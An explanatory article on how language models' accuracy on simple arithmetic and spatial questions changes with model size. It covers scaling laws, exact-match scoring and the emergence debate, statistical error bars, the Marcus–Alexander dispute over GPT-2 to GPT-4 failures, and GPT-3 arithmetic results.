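# How accuracy on simple arithmetic and spatial questions changes with language model size

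## What is measured: model size, simple tasks and the shape of a curve

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build these programs in very different sizes. Small models often fail questions that most people find trivial, while large ones usually get them right. As size increases, accuracy may climb steadily, stay near zero and then jump, or fall for a while before it recovers.

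In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 some easy prompts to complete. One was a small addition problem in which two trophies are on a table and another is added. GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, about location, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home. GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England". Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a blog post about what such errors mean, reprints both answers.

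The errors drew attention because GPT-2 wrote fluent English and had learned from a very large amount of text. Marcus concluded that its knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" and that the field should invest in different approaches. The blog's author expected a larger model of the same kind to get such questions right. Part of that disagreement can be tested by giving models of several sizes the same questions and plotting how many each one answers correctly.

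### Parameters, data, compute and loss

A model first splits its input into tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens, with "preposterous" split into three. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Vocabularies usually contain 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. To write an answer, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It uses the same procedure for arithmetic and spatial questions as for any other text. A model that answers "124" when asked for 48 plus 76 has given a high probability to the token or tokens that spell 124.

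Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in a large body of text, the training data. It then adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens a little more probable. "Model size" means the number of parameters. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, has 175 billion. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

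Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that training takes about six operations per parameter per training token. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations and the smallest roughly 2 × 10^20.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in a text held back from training. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Some authors report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes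 perplexity as a common measure for comparing different developers' models.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. With enough data, they found, loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 16%, and halving it through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many. Similar laws hold for training data and for compute. The loss falls slowly but very regularly, though it has to level off somewhere because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes a floor in the formula, and treats the law as a description of particular experiments rather than a theorem.

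Accuracy on a given task may not improve as loss falls. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and sums make up a tiny part of it, so a model can lower its loss by predicting grammar and names better while its addition stays as bad as before. In the GPT-3 family, loss fell smoothly across the eight sizes, but scores on ANLI, a test of language rather than arithmetic, did not improve in the same way. ANLI is a deliberately difficult set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The seven smaller models all scored about the same as guessing, and only the largest did somewhat better.

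The content of the training data also matters. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a model trained only on C4, a collection of web pages. Its accuracy on general questions followed the usual trend with scale, but its scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance.

### The tasks and how researchers score them

Four kinds of question count as simple here.

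- Arithmetic: "What is 48 plus 76?"
- Counting: "A box holds a red pen, a key and a blue pen. How many pens are in it?"
- Prepositional reasoning, which means working out where things are from words such as in, on, under and behind: "The coin is in the cup and the cup is under the table. Is the coin under the table?"
- Positional reasoning, which means combining statements about how objects stand to each other: "The lamp is left of the clock and the clock is left of the vase. Is the lamp left or right of the vase?"

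The two spatial tasks are similar, but a model can fail them for different reasons. The coin question depends on the meaning of "in", since whatever is in the cup moves with it. The lamp question uses plain words, and the difficulty is in combining its two statements.

The usual scoring rule for arithmetic is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every character is right. Brown and colleagues scored their ten arithmetic tasks this way, with 2,000 random problems in each. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it gives a near miss, such as "123" for 48 plus 76, the same zero as an unrelated word.

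Exact-match scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose an answer takes five tokens and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. At 90% it is right 59% of the time, and at 99% it is right 95% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that many apparent jumps come from this kind of scoring and disappear under a smoother measure. According to the review of later work in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), this explains some but not all of the irregularity.

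A score means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give. With two options, such as left or right, chance is 50%. ANLI has three options, so chance is about 33%. For addition, chance is close to zero but depends on how the numbers are chosen. Brown and colleagues drew both numbers in their two-digit task evenly from 0 to 99. The most common sum is then 99, so a model that always answered "99" would score 1%. Getting a third of answers right is therefore quite strong evidence of skill at addition, but no evidence of skill on ANLI.

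Accuracy also depends on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests. None of the three changes the model's parameters. Examples can help a large model but hurt a small one. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, few-shot prompting raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model by 10 points and lowered that of the smallest by almost 20. Switching from zero-shot to few-shot prompting may therefore change the slope of the curve as well as its height.

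### Shapes of the curve

Researchers nearly always plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the size by the same factor. One reason is that an ordinary axis from zero to 175 billion parameters would crowd seven of the eight GPT-3 models into the first 8% of its width. The other reason is that, under the power law, multiplying the size by a given factor reduces the loss by the same proportion each time, so the curve becomes a straight line if the loss is also on a logarithmic axis.

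Even on a logarithmic axis, there can be wide gaps between models. Most neighbours in the GPT-3 family differ in size by a factor of two or three, but the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, is a factor of 13. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about 50% to 100% across that step, and because the family has no model in between, we can't tell whether the rise was steep or gradual.

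The accuracies below are invented, for four models that differ only in size.

| Shape | 0.1 billion | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 20% | 45% | 70% | 90% | predictable scaling |
| Flat, then a jump | 2% | 2% | 3% | 80% | emergent ability |
| Plateau | 20% | 60% | 61% | 61% | no settled term |
| Decline | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | inverse scaling |
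| U-shape | 50% | 35% | 30% | 75% | U-shaped scaling |

Monotonic scaling covers any curve that never falls, so the first three rows all qualify. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above random, which could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. The paper notes that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and may change with better training.

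Without the last column of accuracies, a task that is about to jump looks the same as one that no model will ever learn, and a U-shape looks like a decline. This is the basic difficulty in forecasting, and it is not limited to rare cases. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. They classified the other 28 as showing inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless or breakthrough scaling, where "breakthrough" means a jump. Some of the 28 are merely noisy, so the 39% figure does not mean that larger models did worse on most tasks.

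The shape of the curve also depends on how a study is set up. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave a nonmonotonic curve in one study and a clean trend in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was visible in the other study, which covered a wider range.

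Averaging across questions can also hide the shape of a curve. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, split tasks into easy and hard questions. As models grew, accuracy on the hard questions fell and then recovered, while accuracy on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. At first these changes cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once accuracy on the easy questions had passed its dip.

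### Telling a dip from noise

If a smaller model gets 180 of 2,000 addition problems right (9%) and a larger one gets 160 (8%), has accuracy fallen?

A set of test questions is a sample from all the questions that a researcher could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates how much a score varies in this way. For a share p of correct answers on n independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

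SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

For 8%, the standard error is sqrt(0.08 × 0.92 / 2000) = 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points. For 9%, it is sqrt(0.09 × 0.91 / 2000) = 0.0064, or 0.64 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 6.8% to 9.2% for the larger model and 7.7% to 10.3% for the smaller. These ranges overlap, but it is better to test the difference directly. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 0.88 points. The one-point drop is 1.1 times this, and two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. With about 6,000 questions per model, the same gap would reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

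That calculation assumes the two scores come from separate sets of questions. Usually both models answer the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. If the models tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference shrinks from 0.88 to 0.62 points. The drop is then 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but still short of the threshold.

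Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard error formula gives error bars that are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20.

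The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue of simple tasks. A thousand questions made from one template, with only the names of the objects changed, may provide far less information than a thousand unrelated ones. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

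Making many comparisons can also produce false dips. Eight sizes tested on ten tasks make seventy pairs of neighbouring sizes. Even if the two models in every pair were equally good, the 95% rule would flag one or two dips. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking of models, corrected for this, and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

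### Size and generation

A size ladder is a set of models built alike except for size and tested on the same questions. The GPT-3 family comes close to one. Its eight models share their data and design, and only a few training settings vary with size. Different training data therefore can't explain why the larger models did better, but the larger models also used more training compute, because all eight were trained on the same number of tokens.

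A newer model may be larger than an older one, but its developers have usually changed the data and the training method too. Many recent models also go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage, does not depend on this second stage. Reinforcement learning can nevertheless have a large effect on capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their scores for general capability were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

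In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity after the first stage of training, capability scores still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models.

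Pretraining, the first stage, has also changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A plot of accuracy against release date mixes the effects of all these changes with the effect of size. If GPT-2 gives the wrong location for the keys and a model from several years later gives the right one, we can't tell from that comparison how much of the improvement came from the extra parameters.

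## Hand-picked questions put to successive models

Marcus's trophy and keys prompts come from a longer list in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. A second counting problem on the list described four plates with one cookie on each, and GPT-2's total was "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". For a prompt stating that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, its conclusion was that A is bigger than B.

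Other people later put the same prompts to newer models, so there are several years of answers to a few very easy questions.

### Two lists of failures

Marcus had first reported the counting errors on Twitter in October 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which the network had not been specifically trained on. Marcus answered with prompts about places, causes, medical advice and languages, which GPT-2 also got wrong. He argued that the model could predict that a number should come next, but could not keep track of the trophies. A few weeks later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), he proposed instead a hybrid system that would reason with explicit models of the world as well as learn from data.

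GPT-3 appeared in spring 2020 with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) presented six prompts that the new model failed. Two tested spatial reasoning, and none tested arithmetic. In one of the spatial prompts, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes." GPT-2 had failed the same question. In the other, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through, and GPT-3 proposed removing the door and sawing the door in half.

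*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full text of the 157 tests that the article drew on. Four were arithmetic word problems, and GPT-3 got two right. It correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two of six had left and three had joined. On a problem that required subtracting 38 jurors from 60, it first answered twelve, then got the right answer after the testers deleted a stray space at the end of the prompt.

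### The retests

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave an updated version of GPT-3 nine of the GPT-2 prompts and all six from the GPT-3 article. By his count it passed between five and seven of the nine, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 of the six. It now answered both counting questions correctly but got the keys question wrong, continuing "My keys are now" with "in my purse".

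A few days later, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran almost the whole 2020 set, 80 prompts in all, including those GPT-3 had originally passed. In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave its 15 prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, and told it to keep its answers under about 50 words. GPT-4 got all 15 right, including the one about the keys.

The table shows the questions about quantity and location. A dash means that none of these testers reported an answer from that model.

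| Question | Right answer | GPT-2, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies, then one more | 3 | 5 | – | 3 | right |
| Four plates, one cookie on each | 4 | 24 | – | 4 | right |
| Keys left in a pub | in the pub | in a tower in England | – | in my purse | right |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | at the dry cleaner's | wrong | "I have a lot of clothes" | at the dry cleaner's | right |
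| Six frogs, two leave, three join | 7 | – | 7 | 5 | – |
| Sixty jurors, 38 released | 22 | – | 22 | 22 | – |
| 15 trophies, five sold, one added | 11 | – | 15 | 16 | – |

GPT-3 got the fourth arithmetic problem, about sisters giving each other dolls, wrong in both years. Alexander saw both counting failures fixed, while Davis and Marcus saw the arithmetic score fall from two out of four to one. This difference shows how much the result depends on which questions are asked again, but the samples are far too small to show that arithmetic got worse.

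Over the whole set, Davis and Marcus found only a slight improvement, from 45% success in 2020 to 50% in 2022. That comparison understates the change, because the 2020 figure pools answers from two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, Marcus and Davis marked 48 of 82 answers as successes (59%). At 0.7 they marked 23 of 75 (31%). The 2022 run used 0.7 throughout, with otherwise similar settings, so the fairer comparison is 31% with 50%. If we treat the tests as independent, that gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Davis and Marcus noticed that the newer model's answers varied much less at the same temperature, which probably explains some of the gain.

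### The argument over what the failures mean

Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic lists trivial tasks that it fails, a bigger model passes them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. If each new model can do the tasks on the previous list, he argued, then one model's failure at a task is poor evidence that the task lies beyond this kind of system. He did not claim that this refuted Marcus, since someone could upgrade ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching keywords, to fix any particular complaint without giving it anything like human intelligence.

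He overstated the record, though, when he wrote that each of Marcus's examples gets corrected "within a year or two, in the next GPT model". By his own marking, the 2022 model clearly failed the keys prompt and a prompt about a broken water bottle, both already two years old. Those failures weren't corrected until GPT-4.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he thought both models had "a lack of cognitive models of the world". More text gives a model more word sequences to imitate, which fixes individual examples, but new failures remain easy to find. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many within a day of getting access to GPT-4, provided it was basically the same design with more data.

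Alexander declined, because he expected them to succeed. The two men therefore predicted much the same thing, that old failures would disappear and new ones would appear, but they disagreed about why. Marcus thought that keeping track of objects and events needs a mechanism that these models lack and that making them larger would not provide. Alexander thought that enough pattern-matching might turn into a world model, in people as well as machines, though he put the odds at close to 50–50. He tried the prompts on a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model.

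Lists of failures can't settle that, because both views are compatible with a repaired example and with a new failure. It would be more informative to know how many plausible easy questions a tester has to try before the model gets one wrong. Marcus came close to this measure when he conceded that GPT-4 might produce fewer glaring errors per attempt. But nobody in this exchange recorded the number of attempts in a way that would let readers compare models.

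Finding failures was still easy at the end of 2022. Trencseni (2022), in *Testing GPT-3 spatial reasoning and comprehension*, expected GPT-3 to do well. He described a square room with four people in the corners and a fifth, Ed, in the middle, facing the north-west corner. GPT-3 was wrong about who was on Ed's left, on his right and behind him. When Trencseni replaced the compass directions with terms such as "upper left", it got one of the three right. He thought models with enough training data would learn such tasks.

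Alexander also published five predictions with probabilities, two of them with deadlines. He gave a 97% chance that before 2030 someone would release a deep-learning language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than the best of 2022. He gave a 66% chance to a model that makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for instance by beating a ten-year-old on this sort of question.

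In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus basically agreed with the first prediction but found the second too vague, since "deep learning based" could cover a hybrid in which deep learning was only one of a dozen parts. As of December 2026, the first has in substance come true by a wide margin. The second looks likely to come true too, and arguably already has for questions as short and plain as those on the two lists. It is harder to score in general because "embarrassing" has no agreed meaning, and the strongest models still fail some simple tasks in systematic tests.

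The other three predictions are about how artificial general intelligence will eventually be built, and have no dates. Marcus accepted bets on two of them. He gave a 90% chance that the field needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it needs to build in explicit symbol manipulation. Alexander put these chances at 60% and 34%.

### Selection and chance

The score on a list made only of questions a model failed is almost certain to improve when the questions are asked again. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 40 questions right, and a critic asks each one once and publishes the 20 or so that it fails. If someone asks the same model those 20 again, it will get about ten right, raising the score from zero to about 50% without any change in the model.

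The published GPT-3 failures show the effect. Marcus and Davis had run five of the six questions at both temperatures, and two of the five, about a dining table and about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, passed on the same model in the same month at the temperature the article did not quote. Two years later, Alexander counted 4.5 of the six as passes, while Davis and Marcus's own rerun gave three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. Some real improvement is likely, but six questions are too few to distinguish it from luck.

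GPT-2's answers were even less stable. Marcus gave it the same prompt about a man from Delphi in Greece three times, and its three answers for the man's most likely language were Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

Davis and Marcus raised a related objection, that Alexander retested only failures and so could detect improvement but not deterioration. He would have missed a change like the one on the frogs question, which was answered correctly in 2020 and incorrectly in 2022. Their own set is not a neutral sample either. They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered sensibly without keeping a record of them. In 2020 they called the resulting totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the set to measure progress, but two years later they used it for roughly that purpose.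 Davis described a further collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), as somewhat cherry-picked for failure. He left out about ten right answers to variants of one story.

GPT-4's perfect score is less affected by this problem, since a model would rarely get all 15 prompts right by luck alone. But 15 prompts is a small sample, so the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 100%. The interval applies to questions like these, not to easy questions in general.

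### Wording and marking

Some of the prompts have more than one sensible continuation. Alexander pointed out that someone who writes "My keys are now" usually means that the keys have moved. When he asked the 2022 model directly where the keys are if a person leaves them on a table in a bar and goes home, it answered that they are on the table in the bar. By that test the model could already do the task, and the original question partly measured whether the model recognised the prompt as a puzzle.

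Marcus and Davis had encountered this defence before. In one of their six examples of failure, GPT-3 declared the narrator dead after a drink of cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it. They had found a wording that led the model to the right answer, but they replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Both points are fair. Success under one wording is evidence that the model can do the task, but someone relying on the model needs it to succeed under most wordings.

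Framing can also change the answer within a single conversation. A commenter on *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described asking GPT-3 to play the physicist Stephen Hawking and trying a version of the cookie problem. As Hawking, GPT-3 gave a total of eight cookies for three plates with one cookie each. It then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the total to three. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 had handled all of the examples well, though a stricter marker would have counted this one as wrong.

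Critics also mark answers differently. In one of the six GPT-3 prompts, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court. Alexander got nearly the same continuation from the 2022 model as Davis and Marcus did. He gave his half a point, while Davis and Marcus marked theirs a failure, partly because it suggested that a court might allow bathing suits in hot weather.

### Leaked answers and other changes

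Once a question is public, a later model may have been trained on it. Marcus raised this possibility in his reply to Alexander, since OpenAI keeps its training data secret. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reported that GPT-3 now gave the same sensible answer every time to a question it had earlier answered with varying nonsense, and suggested that people might have corrected such answers by hand. In their 2020 article, Marcus and Davis also published solutions, which for the dining table were to tip it on its side or take off its legs. In 2022 the model's answer was to remove the legs when Alexander asked, and to turn the table sideways when Davis and Marcus asked. Those are also the obvious answers, so the match is only weak evidence that the model was trained on the article.

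The best way to check for memorised answers is to ask a new question of the same kind. Alexander did this for each prompt and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of prompts and saw no drop in performance. These results make simple memorisation a less likely explanation, but neither tester reported enough variants to estimate accuracy.

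Even if the newer models genuinely fixed every earlier failure, size may not be the reason. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the training text grew from 40 to 450 gigabytes along with the number of parameters. Alexander called the 2022 model a bigger GPT-3, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT. Fortune (2022) reported that InstructGPT starts out much like GPT-3 in basic design and training, and that OpenAI created it to follow instructions and stick to facts. Extra parameters may therefore explain little or none of the improvement from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 without stating its size or describing its data, so its 15 right answers can't be placed on a curve of accuracy against size, which requires a size ladder (a set of models trained alike at different sizes).

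## Arithmetic in models that differ only in size

Brown and colleagues gave the same ten arithmetic tasks to all eight models in the GPT-3 family, which differ only in size. Eight of the tasks were addition or subtraction of numbers with two to five digits. The other two were multiplication of two-digit numbers and problems that combine three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4*8).

The table gives few-shot accuracy on three of the tasks, with 50 solved examples at the start of each prompt. Each score is the share of 2,000 random problems for which the model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

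| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit subtraction | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.05% | 1.35% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.10% | 2.90% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.15% | 2.70% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.35% | 2.85% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.65% | 4.25% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 1.05% | 6.10% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 9.20% | 7.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 94.2% | 29.2% |

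On two-digit addition, the 760-million-parameter model scored slightly below the 350-million-parameter one, but the difference is only about one standard error. The zero-shot scores on the three-number problems show clearer dips.

Even a score of a few per cent may overstate a small model's skill. In about 4% of the multiplication problems, at least one of the two numbers is 0 or 1. A model that could only write 0 or copy a number would therefore get about 4% right, and none of the five smallest models did noticeably better than that.

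Longer numbers were much harder. The largest model got about 26% of four-digit problems right and just under 10% of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model got half the two-digit sums right but only 0.4% of the four-digit ones.

The number of solved examples in the prompt also changed how accuracy rose with model size. With no examples, the largest model's accuracy on two-digit addition was 77%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's was 15%. With one example, the scores were 99.6% and 73%. The 13-billion model scored 17 points higher with one example than with 50, a gap too large to be due to chance, and the 2.7- and 6.7-billion models also did better with one. Someone who looked only at the one-example scores would conclude that models learn to add at a smaller size.

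### A check for memorised sums

A model might answer correctly because the same problem appeared in its training data. To test this, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written either with symbols or with words. They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems (0.8%) and two of the 2,000 subtraction problems (0.1%). The largest model got 80% of the addition problems and 94% of the subtraction problems right, so memorized copies could account for very few of its correct answers. It also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating answers rather than recalling them.

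The paper does not report a search of the training data for two-digit sums, where memorising is more plausible. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, compared with a million for numbers up to 999, and the training data might contain many of the two-digit sums. The perfect score on two-digit addition is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than the 94% on three-digit subtraction.

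### The gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters

Brown and colleagues noted a "significant jump" in arithmetic accuracy between their second-largest and largest models, which differ in size by a factor of 13, or almost four doublings.

On two-digit addition, accuracy rose by 44 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, about one doubling, and by another 45 points over the next four doublings. The steepest observed rise therefore comes before the gap. On three-digit subtraction, however, nearly all of the improvement, from 9% to 94%, falls inside the gap. The eight scores are consistent with a steady rise of about 23 points per doubling, but also with almost all of the rise happening at once, at either 20 billion or 150 billion parameters.

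### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* uses these results as examples of emergence. It lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion.

The paper found the same pattern in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many researchers contributed. One of its arithmetic tests consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Accuracy on this test stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. Neither figure can be a fixed requirement for arithmetic, since the two differ by a factor of five. Training also affects the size at which models improve. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out their working on eight-digit addition, doing so began to help at 40 million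 parameters.

The paper uses Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, to illustrate how hard it is to predict such abilities. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design, beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, so it would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-3's results that more parameters would not help.

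### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), set out the objection that exact match can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model gets each of an answer's n digits right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then

P(exact match) = p^n

For a four-digit answer, this gives:

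| Accuracy per digit, p | Exact match, p^4 | Average number of wrong digits, 4(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.04 |

The exact-match score is p^n, where p is the accuracy on each digit and n is the number of digits, so its slope is n × p^(n−1). For a four-digit answer, raising p by one percentage point adds about half a point to the score when p is 0.5 and almost three points when p is 0.9. The average number of wrong digits falls by the same amount for each point added to p.

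Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token falls smoothly with model size, following a power law. The probability of the right token is *e* raised to minus the loss, so the probability of n right tokens in a row is *e* raised to minus n times the loss. They acknowledged that tokens aren't independent, but found that the formula produced curves much like the published ones.

They then tested the idea on GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They also marked the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. Improvement was smooth by that measure, so the difference must come from the marking.

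Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the original tests had too few problems to measure very low accuracy. With 2,000 problems, a model that gets 1 in 10,000 right will usually score zero. When they generated more problems, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance on both tasks, even under exact match. There are signs of this in the original results. On three-digit subtraction, the six smallest models got 1, 2, 3, 7, 13 and 21 problems right out of 2,000. The counts rise with each increase in model size, although they look like a flat line on a graph that runs from 0% to 100%. Always answering "0" would give about two right answers, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with seven, was probably doing slightly better than that.

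However, the re-scoring covered only the four GPT-3 sizes that OpenAI offered to outside users at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without the 13-billion model, the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, about twice the ratio in the original study. A smooth line through the four points can't rule out a jump between those two sizes.

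We can use the formula to estimate accuracy per digit for all eight of the original models. About four-fifths of the answers to the three-digit subtraction problems have three digits, so we take the cube root of each score. From the smallest model to the largest, this gives 8%, 10%, 11%, 15%, 19%, 22%, 45% and 98%. Accuracy per digit rose slowly over much of the range where exact-match scores were nearly flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But it rose by only 3 points between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and then by 23 points between 6.7 and 13 billion. These estimates are crude, since the digits aren't independent and the first few figures are based on a handful of right answers. Still, they suggest that the acceleration was real, although exact match exaggerated it.

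Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence across BIG-bench and found that more than 92% of them involved one of two scoring rules. One was exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gave a full point if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise. This supports their argument, though less strongly if most BIG-bench tasks used those two rules anyway.

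*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, criticises another part of this analysis. To find possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues had used a score that divides the total rise in accuracy by the median step between successive models. In the survey's example, four models have accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10 points, which gives a result of 8.5, too low to count as emergence even though the last step is 70 points. The survey also reports that some tasks remain discontinuous when the measure changes, including modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock.

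### The probability of the right answer

Edit distance still depends on the model's final answer. It is more direct to look at the probabilities behind that answer. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked GPT-3 models of different sizes "What is 6 times 4?" and recorded the probability of each possible number.

The smallest models favoured small numbers close to the 6 and the 4 in the question. Somewhat larger models gave more weight to multiples of 4 and of 6, as if they had recognised that the question was about multiplication. The largest models answered 24 with confidence. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly as model size increased, but Henighan and colleagues also described distinct "phases of learning", in which models first fail to understand the question, then grasp it roughly, and then answer it correctly.

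The example also shows how a jump can arise even when the answer is short. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, 24, rises gradually from 20% to 30% as model size increases, while that of the most probable wrong answer, 12, stays at 25%. If the model always writes its most probable answer, its score on this question goes from zero to one once the probability of 24 passes 25%.

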